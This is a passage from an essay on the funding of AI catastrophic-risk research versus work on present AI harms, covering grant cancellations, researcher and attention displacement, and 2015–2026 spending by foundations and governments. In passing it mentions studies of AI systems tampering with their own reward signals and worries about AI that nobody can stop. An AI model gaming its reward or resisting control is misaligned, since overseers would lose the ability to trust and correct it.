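The later record is mixed. Fourteen foundations joined one or both of the joint pledges, while catastrophic-risk research has depended heavily on one funder. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) puts the money Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research at $336 million. The Humanity AI commitment is larger, but it is a five-year pledge that also covers schools, libraries and the arts. Nothing in the record suggests that independent research institutes working on present harms, such as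 Gebru's, were better funded than those working on catastrophic risk.

### Support that governments withdrew

Premise 4 also includes a forecast, that present harms could expect more support from others. Since 2025 governments have made that a riskier assumption.

In April 2025 NSF cancelled about 430 grants worth $328 million. Nearly two dozen of them concerned disinformation, election security and related subjects (Nextgov/FCW, *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). By mid-May the total had passed 1,400 grants and $1 billion (Myers, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, 2025). In September a judge declined to halt the termination of more than 1,600 grants (Lakhani, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*, 2025).

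Describing the $1 billion as money taken from research on AI's harms would be wrong, because most of the grants in the May total concerned diversity, and many of the misinformation projects were about people more than machines. A Vanderbilt psychologist, for instance, lost a grant to study how repetition reinforces lies. The total also kept changing, because a court order in June required NSF to reinstate some awards (NSF, 2025).

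A few of the cancelled projects clearly concerned present harms from AI. The Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant for a tool to detect fake videos and photos. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. That description closely matches the title of a University of Connecticut project in the Amazon programme's last round, so the cuts may have affected that programme too.

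Some grant cancellations are hard to explain by the subject of the research. Eric Wustrow of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for research on evading censorship in China, and guessed that officials had reacted to the word "censorship". Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a terminated grant on cells that show remarkable "diversity", though the reason is unclear. Somebody would have to read the grant abstracts one by one to add up how much funding research on AI's harms lost.

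NSF now says it will not support research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. Officials contend that such research led to the censorship of conservatives, but Myers found no evidence that any of the studies had done so. Facebook and Twitter, which once supported this kind of research, have also backed away from moderating what their users see.

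Government institutes also changed direction. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or AI-driven disinformation. According to Biometric Update, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told scientists working with its AI safety institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The British change mainly affected research on present harms, but the American instruction affected research on catastrophic risk too.

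By the grantmakers' own reasoning, these withdrawals are a reason to fund research on bias, because they make it more neglected. A funder who had declined to fund it because governments were supporting it should have reconsidered in 2025.

### Neglected topics and neglected people

Critics often mean the neglect of people, who may have little power to make anyone deal with what is happening to them. These people can be neglected even when the topic is well studied. For example, researchers might publish many papers on measuring fairness while a man who lost his benefits because of an algorithm cannot find a lawyer.

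Political attention is not funding, and it may not outlast the government that gives it. The 2023 pledge responded to needs that Vice President Kamala Harris identified the same day, but eighteen months later a different administration was cancelling grants.

The ITN framework does not account for who suffers from a problem, but a donor can. If a donor gives ten times the usual weight to losses among the worst off, and the worst off bear all of some present harm, k for work on that harm rises tenfold. That cancels a tenfold advantage for catastrophic risk research from being more neglected. The disagreement is then the kind of value conflict 80,000 Hours describes, with the critics now in the position of the donor who cares more than others do.

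Loi and colleagues, who wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that the money went to long-term risks because these suit technology companies by not threatening current profits. In their view, profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. This may help explain why the subject appeals to wealthy technologists, but a cause can have self-interested supporters and still be important. Some proposals for reducing catastrophic risk, such as the licences for training large models that some safety researchers favor, would also seriously constrain the companies' business.

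They also object to the arithmetic, writing that if one multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, no present concern can compete. This is a fair criticism of some longtermist arguments, but the case for the research does not depend on future people. With 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and a sceptic can dispute it without any argument about infinity.

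Their deeper objection is that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a violation of somebody's rights. Anyone who accepts this disagrees with premise 1, that donors should give where the next dollar does the most good, and spending figures cannot resolve that disagreement.

Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might make it harder for countries to cooperate, which might leave them unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it far less attention, though they accept that the idea needs empirical research. If they are right, some work on present harms is also work on catastrophic risk, so the two sums compared in premise 4 overlap.

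### Voters, courts and regulators

Funders can reply that victims of present harms vote, sue and complain to regulators, so help will come without the funders' money. Events in 2026 support this for some harms. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates from both parties in the American midterm elections talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The European Union's ban on apps that create fake nude images of people took effect in December.

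Politicians try hard not to upset parents, workers and people who pay electricity bills, but other victims received less protection. The law that introduced the European ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. High-risk systems include many that assess borrowers, decide who gets public benefits or help examine asylum claims. The people these systems turn down often cannot vote or cannot afford a lawyer.

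The funders' reply therefore works well for harms from chatbots but poorly for harms from AI used in asylum decisions. Premise 4 groups all present harms together as if they had the same level of support, but some have powerful supporters and others have almost none. A donor who wants to apply neglectedness consistently should assess each harm separately.

Lawsuits and laws also pay for little research. A settlement may compensate a family and persuade a company to change its product, but somebody still has to find out what the system did and to how many people. When researchers lose their grants, plaintiffs and regulators lose a source of evidence. Public worry about AI is not specific to present harms either. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which the Mellon Foundation cites, half of American adults said that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Some may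 have been thinking of biased loan decisions and others of AI systems that nobody can stop.

### Who may decide what a democracy has overlooked

Calling a problem neglected, meaning that it gets too little support, implies that other people have their priorities wrong. Some critics object to private donors making that judgement for a democracy, even when the donors may be right. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, raised this objection in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*. They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks and harms count.

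Loi and colleagues give an example of how donors' judgement can affect the law. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this direct influence. The placement shows access, but it doesn't show that Katz changed any decision. Heinrich, who was elected, was free to ignore his advice.

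In *Just Giving* (2018), Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argues that the independence that lets foundations take risks also leaves nobody able to punish them for serving people badly. He adds that the public pays part of the cost of whatever a donor chooses to support, through tax relief. Reich still defends foundations that use their independence for slow and risky experiments, because the public can then adopt what works and drop the rest.

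This defence fits the early research grants well. In 2016, few voters would have supported a study of AI systems tampering with their own reward signals, and anyone was free to reject the results. The defence fits grants for political influence less well, because those can affect the law before the public has had a chance to judge the experiment.

The objection to private funders also applies to those who support work on present harms. The Ford and Mellon foundations are unelected too. Humanity AI invites communities to set the agenda, but the foundations had already chosen the subjects and the amount of money. DAIR describes its research as rooted in communities, yet its tax filing shows that Gebru can name up to four of its directors. These facts don't discredit their work, but they mean that a critic cannot object to Coefficient merely because it is private.

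The critic also can't simply defer to elected governments, because an elected administration stopped paying for misinformation research, and many of the people who question Coefficient's judgement would like foundations to replace that money. It is more defensible to judge donors by how they decide, including whether they publish their reasons and whether the people affected have any say. By this standard, Open Philanthropy's retreat from its early transparency counts against it.

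Funders can also answer that AI affects more people than the voters of one country. Foreigners would suffer in a global catastrophe but cannot vote in US elections, and people not yet born cannot vote anywhere. A donor who considers their interests may correct a bias in democratic politics.

Nobody appointed donors to speak for future people, who cannot complain if donors misjudge their interests. People living in other countries today can complain. DAIR spent about $212,000 on work in sub-Saharan Africa in the year to June 2025, its largest regional total outside the United States, and people there can say whether the research addresses their problems. Many victims of present harms also lack a vote where the decisions are made, including refugees and the workers abroad who label data for AI companies. If having no vote is a reason for private donors to step in, it is as much a reason to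 pay for a refugee's lawyer as for research on future AI systems.

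## Whether money for catastrophic-risk research takes from work on present harms

A grant for research on future AI systems sets back work on present harms, such as a lawyer's work for a refugee, only if it diverts resources that work would otherwise have had. Premise 5 of the grantmakers' argument is that the grants do not divert such resources. Testing this premise means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the grants, separately for money, researchers' time, and public and political attention.

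A little displacement would not defeat the case for the grants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar does 10 units of good in catastrophic-risk research and 4 units in work on present harms, and that each dollar granted to that research takes 20 cents from work on present harms. The net good is 10 − (0.2 × 4) = 9.2 units, only slightly less than the 10 units without displacement. A critic who swaps the two values gets 4 − (0.2 × 10) = 2 units, half of the 4 units without displacement. The same displacement therefore matters much more to people who already thought the money was misplaced.

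### Where the money would have gone

Most of the money for catastrophic-risk research came from Tuna and Moskovitz. If Karnofsky had decided against AI risk in 2016, the couple would probably have given more to global health or farm animal welfare, or kept the money for later. Algorithmic bias does not seem to have been their next choice, so AI safety is more likely to have taken money from a malaria charity than from Gebru's institute.

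The effect on other foundations is harder to judge. They made their joint pledges for work on present harms in 2023 and 2025, after catastrophic risk had become well known, so the attention to it did not stop them from funding that work. But they might have pledged more without that attention, or pledged partly in response to it.

A private grant can also change how a government spends its own money. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a joint research programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), it planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that was the whole private share, taxpayers were to supply the other $15 million.

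Whether the $5 million added to public funds or steered them depends on what NSF would have done without it.

| What NSF would have done alone | Effect on safety research | Effect on other NSF research |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $15 million on safety | Gains $5 million | None |
| Spent $20 million on safety | None | Gains $5 million |
| Spent nothing extra on safety | Gains $20 million | Loses $15 million |

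Other research loses money only if NSF would not have run the programme without a partner. NSF has not said what it would have done. It may already have been interested in safety but needed a partner to start a dedicated programme that year, in which case it would have funded some safety research alone, but less.

NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners, and the private partners had no say over individual awards. The partners could observe, read the proposals and unsigned reviews, and later see the grantees' reports. But by helping to pay for a programme on a particular subject, they had already done nearly all that a donor needs to do to steer public research.

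Amazon, NSF's partner in the fairness programme, did not help select projects either. An NSF official told Nextgov that the agency had already been funding fairness research "for some time", which makes it more likely that Amazon's money added to an existing effort. A critic who objects in principle to private donors influencing which subjects NSF funds would have to object to both partnerships.

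According to NSF, the fairness programme's final deadline for proposals was in August 2021, a year and a half before the safety programme opened. One NSF division, Information and Intelligent Systems, was involved in both. The timing is consistent with the safety programme having replaced the fairness programme, but no other evidence suggests that it did. Two other computing divisions also ran the safety programme, so any money it diverted could have come from almost any area of computer science.

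Even if the private money did steer public funds, some of those funds went to work that could reduce present harms. In the first round of awards, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, including a monitor for self-driving cars and home robots at Princeton and a stress test for autonomous vehicles at the University of Virginia. Another team studied power grids. A Harvard project covered the safety of generative AI in both the near and the long term, and researchers at UCLA and Illinois hoped to prevent bias and discrimination as well as keep AI systems in line with human values.

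### What it costs to move a scientist

Earmarked money can change what a laboratory studies without anyone ordering the change. A professor who needs to pay students reads a call for proposals and writes a proposal that fits it. If it is funded, the professor hires people for three or four years to work on that topic. They learn its methods, publish on it and cite those publications when they apply for the next grant. The professor has less time to supervise anything else.

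Researchers quoted in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* say they tailor their topics and methods to what they think funders will support, sometimes at the expense of their own interests. But one also described writing large proposals to generate income and using a small part of it for the research the scientists cared about. A laboratory's research may therefore have changed less than its grant titles suggest.

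*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what it costs to make scientists change topic. Myers, an economist, used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds some research on topics that scientists propose and some through requests for applications on topics the agency picks. He measured how closely the wording of each request matched the abstracts of a scientist's earlier papers (Dinerstein, 2019, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*). He then modelled how that similarity, the money on offer and the likely competition affected whether the scientist applied.

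Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

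One standard deviation is a small change. Dinerstein's example is a vaccine researcher who switches from one virus to another but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. He also puts the premium at about 65 percent of the award, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, so the exact cost is uncertain. The published article's abstract gives no figure and says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding". It adds that the extra cost may be worth paying, because targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists.

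NSF's safety awards were much smaller than Myers's estimate implies would be needed to get researchers to change subjects. The smaller awards offered up to $800,000 over as long as three years, or about $267,000 a year, and the larger ones up to $1.5 million over as long as four, or $375,000 a year. Computer scientists may need less money to switch than biologists, since they have fewer animals and instruments to replace. Still, the awards probably went mostly to people already working close to the subject. Without the programme, an expert on robot safety would more likely have kept studying robots than switched to mortgage algorithms.

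This is fairly good evidence that the grants did not pull many established researchers out of AI ethics. It is less reassuring about students, who have not yet built a career around one topic and should take much less money to influence. Open Philanthropy says that under 5 percent of its spending in the area went to student groups, courses and the like. If Myers is right about how much it costs to move researchers to new topics later in their careers, even a small share could greatly affect what researchers study for decades.

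No one knows what those students would have done otherwise. Some might have studied algorithmic bias, but others would have joined an AI company, gone into finance or worked on another of effective altruism's causes. A funder could find out by comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly won a fellowship and applicants who narrowly missed one. If many of the unsuccessful applicants went into AI ethics, Gebru's complaint that catastrophic risk had "hijacked" the conversation would also apply to recruitment.

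### What frightening headlines do to readers

Gebru was talking about attention, which is what critics most often say catastrophic-risk research takes from work on present harms. A House of Lords committee has also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

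The best direct test of the idea is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

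Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about AI wiping out humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

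Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's rated capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
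|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After a correction for testing many hypotheses at once, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction to a distraction effect. The fall of 0.42 has an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A second such fall would have given the critics some support, but in the third experiment the rating rose slightly. A calculation from the published P value shows that this result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

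Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The design makes distraction hard to detect because participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a newspaper has only one lead story and a donor has a limited budget. The first two experiments did include ranking questions, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi test the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. They also chose what everyone read, so the experiments don't capture any effect of news outlets running stories about extinction instead of stories about people who lost their benefits.

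*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, makes a similar distinction. The experiments are evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, in which individuals stop caring about present harms, but they do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

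### Distraction as an argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, address the institutional version of the argument. They found that critics had mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so they rebuilt it with explicit premises. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The argument's conclusion is that such talk distracts from the harm AI causes today.

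They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about existential risk. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, but in those they usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that threaten their brands. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

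Swoboda and colleagues' main political example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, then vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they concede that there may be some distraction. For instance, someone worried about biased loan decisions might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might consider that a waste of effort.

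The paper helps rebut the claim that politicians have forgotten present harms, which California's record contradicts, but it is weaker against the claim that they would otherwise have done more about them. If ChatGPT made people worry about every kind of harm at once, attention to present harms could have risen, but by less than attention to extinction risk. The four effects also concern public debate, so the analysis provides little evidence on whether grants moved researchers or staff. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though most of it is easy to check.

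### Fellows in Congress

The experiments and the philosophical analysis did not measure how legislators divide their time. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She also thought that requiring licences for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competition. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees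 did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He also said that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most.

His reply is more about control and motive than displacement. In an August 2022 document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy had also written that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it welcomed diverse views.

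Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Politico a better reason to expect work on catastrophic risks to displace work on present harms. He said Congress has so little time for technology that "we get one shot" before it stops paying attention. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Both can be right, because a think tank can hire more analysts even though Congress's time is limited.

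The fellows' effect depends partly on who would otherwise have filled their posts. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that government offices lack staff who understand technology. If a post would have stayed empty, the fellow gave the senator more capacity to deal with AI issues of every kind, but the senator may have heard less about present harms if the fellow took the place of someone from another scheme, such as TechCongress. Raji's allies had few people to send to these offices. Civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but she described the other side as much better organised.

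Someone could test the charge by counting the hearings, bills and staff hours that offices devoted to each subject before and after a fellow arrived, then comparing the change with that in similar offices without a fellow. The comparison would still be imperfect, because senators who accept an AI fellow are probably more interested in AI to begin with. Present harms were prominent in the 2026 midterm campaigns, which suggests that any displacement in Washington was neither complete nor permanent.

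### Harms from systems that work

The funders also argue that work on one kind of harm helps with the other, because both have the cause Levine described. Open Philanthropy's staff said that nobody thinks worrying about a catastrophic rise in sea level distracts from the damage extreme weather does now, and they saw no reason to think differently about AI. On this view, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics are working toward common goals, and some of the same safeguards may protect people from both kinds of harm.

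The comparison works for the climate because cutting emissions reduces both dangers. But a dollar spent on solar panels does not rebuild a flooded village, so the two can still compete for money. A climate comparison by Swoboda and colleagues shows the same difficulty. They defend the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit by pointing out that climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss and air pollution. That may be a sensible way to run a summit, but it leaves less time for other subjects.

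AI's harms also have less of a common cause than those of climate change. Suppose a police force uses face recognition software. If the software mistakes a passer-by for a suspect, it has failed to do what the police wanted, and research on reliability could prevent a wrongful arrest. But if the software correctly identifies everyone at a peaceful protest, it has worked as intended, and making it more reliable would make matters worse for the protesters.

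NSF's programme shows how easily such a case can fall outside safety research. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system and provide rigorous evidence that it met that definition. Criminal justice was one possible setting. A face recognition system could do very well on this kind of test, but the test would not address whether the police should have the system at all.

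In catastrophic misuse, too, the AI system does what its user wants, as when it helps a terrorist design a pathogen. The funders' account of a shared cause therefore does not cover all catastrophic risks either. Remedies for misuse include training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting who can use them and keeping records of what customers do. Some of these could also limit surveillance by private companies, but they are much less useful when the customer is a government that writes its own rules.

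In that situation people depend on courts, journalists and campaigners. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation may have helped somewhat, but technical research on making AI do what its designers intend does almost nothing for the protesters. If funding for that research also drew a civil liberties lawyer or a senator's aide away from work on surveillance, the protesters would be worse off than without it.

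## What governments, AI companies and foundations now spend on safety

Current spending on catastrophic AI risk affects both how neglected it is and how much other work its funding could displace. Nobody publishes an official total. Foundations list their grants, governments announce budgets and AI companies disclose very little, so any estimate has to combine different kinds of figures.

### What to count

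The amount a funder announces can be much larger than the amount it has paid out. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people looking for grants, cites a September report on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and approved more than $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out just under $200 million. Government figures are also usually budgets rather than actual spending. DSIT (2025), Britain's science department, warns that its published allocations are a guide and may not match its final spending.

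Many announcements also cover several years. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, less than the £66 million that Britain's AI Security Institute had for a single year. Nvidia is also giving computing power instead of cash, which may cost it less than the stated value.

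Anyone adding up safety spending can count the same dollar twice if one fund gives it to another, which then gives it to a researcher. Coefficient Giving's investments can cause a similar error. It invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so someone could count the same money once as safety spending and again as a gift to global health.

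Deciding what counts as safety spending is hard. Protecting a model from thieves may prevent a catastrophe, but it also protects a trade secret. Content moderation mostly addresses present harms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the kind of answers they prefer, came partly from safety research, but companies now use it to make chatbots more helpful. If all of this counts as safety, AI companies are spending enormous sums on it.

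According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Britain's October 2026 budget package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for defences against biological threats, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. The safety total is £120 million on a narrow definition that counts only the institute, and £415 million on a broad one that counts all four items.

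The table uses the narrow definition as far as the sources allow. It leaves out content moderation, ordinary product training and general cyber defence. Pounds are converted at about $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Year | Philanthropy | Governments | Companies' own safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A few million dollars | No dedicated institute | Unknown |
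| 2019 | About $40 million | No dedicated institute | Unknown |
| 2023 | About $80 million | $11 million in US research grants, plus part of Britain's first £100 million | Unknown |
| 2024 | About $88 million | About $20 million from US agencies, plus part of Britain's first £100 million | $32 million (a guess) |
| 2025 | About $566 million | About $99 million for the British and US institutes | $400–700 million (a guess) |
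| 2026 | Up to $1.85 billion (a forecast) | About $91 million for the same institutes, plus any of Britain's extra £120 million due this year | Unknown |

### Foundations and private donors

Early estimates of safety spending are rough. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey on an effective altruist forum, lists estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The 2017 estimate must leave out Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which alone was worth $10 million a year. Whether that grant counts as safety spending depends on the definition used.

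For 2023, the survey counts about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects. These add up to about $80 million, with a little double counting because Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year. The survey's 2024 total is $111.2 million, but this includes $10 million from NSF and about $13 million from funds set up by AI companies. Private donors supplied the other $88 million or so.

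Even these totals vary by source. The survey puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total 2024 grants at $19.86 million, of which $13.2 million went to AI safety. The fund's own chart, which Manifund cites, shows $41 million for the same year, though it may include grants made outside the main rounds. If the chart is right and the same share went to AI safety, philanthropic spending on AI safety passed $100 million in 2024.

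Manifund, which runs an online platform for small grants, lists 13 funders in its bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026. By its figures, they gave about $566 million in total in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The next largest amounts expected in 2026 are $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis, a British foundation that pools money from over a dozen donors, are each expected to give $100 million.

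The table overstates the growth in philanthropy between 2024 and 2025, which appears to be more than sixfold. The bulletin counts funders that the survey left out, including Longview and Macroscopic, and the whole of a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks, which gave $85 million in 2025 and presumably supports some work on other dangers. Much of the growth is real, however. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, while the survey lists $63.6 million from it for 2024. Differences in classification are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

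Double counting has a fairly small effect on the 2026 total. Five of the bulletin's 13 funders mainly pass on other people's money, and together they expect to give $108 million in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. Subtracting both amounts reduces the total from $1.85 billion to about $1.7 billion. This probably overcorrects, since some of the five have donors who appear nowhere else on the list. Longview is harder to correct for because its clients may also give through other funds.

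Much of the 2026 total consists of targets, and some of it covers more than AI safety. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic says it will give "up to" $100 million, a figure that also covers its work on animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also includes defences against pandemics and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants.

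The grants that outsiders can trace add up to roughly $600 million, a third of the forecast. By mid-October, Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million for 2026. Coefficient had disclosed three more grants elsewhere: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years (which may include the $36 million that TNW reported), and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These bring its known total to about $527 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended $63 million, and two smaller funders have reported about $16 million between them. Public lists lag behind decisions, so the true figure for 2026 is probably somewhere between $600 million and the forecast.

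The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million was more than twice the high end of its estimate for the round. Its Fairness Track grew from $1.8 million in 2025 to $8 million, about 13 percent of the total, so some of the new money in AI safety may be going to work on present harms.

Manifund also maintains Trace, a database of AI safety grants. *Announcing Trace*, published in August 2026, put the total at $2.8 billion since 2003, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. The database also grows when someone adds an old grant, so the $700 million increase in under three months is not a measure of new giving. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses for funders that do not report. One fund appears with $47 million in grants, of which Trace lists only 9 percent individually.

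Humanity AI has pledged an average of $100 million a year for work on AI's present effects, less than a fifth of what the private donors in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025. Humanity AI's is only one pledge, but these figures do not support the claim that foundations now neglect catastrophic risk compared with Gebru's field.

### Government institutes

Britain has the best-funded government institute. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. DSIT planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations". In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million without saying how many years it would cover. If it covers three years, the annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

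The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, but nobody has published how much each one gave. Crediting all £27 million to the British government therefore counts some company and foundation money as public spending.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky science, has a budget of £184 million for 2025/26, rising to £400 million in 2029/30. Most of that money goes to work unrelated to AI safety. Its main safety programme, Safeguarded AI, is worth about $74 million over several years and aims to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour.

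The United States spends much less on its institute, though it is home to most of the leading AI companies. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had at least $55 million for all its AI work. *NIST Budget Update*, by the officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the centre's budget as $11 million and describes a request to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The administration made this request while proposing to cut NIST's total budget, excluding projects that members of Congress had added, from about $1.18 billion to $854 million.

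Only some of the extra $17 million would pay for safety work. The plan includes testing whether AI systems pose cybersecurity risks or could help with chemical or biological weapons, but also promoting American AI abroad and studying Chinese models. Congress had not approved it by early December. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The current stopgap budget expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

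Budgets also don't show how well an institute works. The American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials say the White House has asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre may be spending its $10 million well, but outsiders have less evidence to judge that by than they did a year ago.

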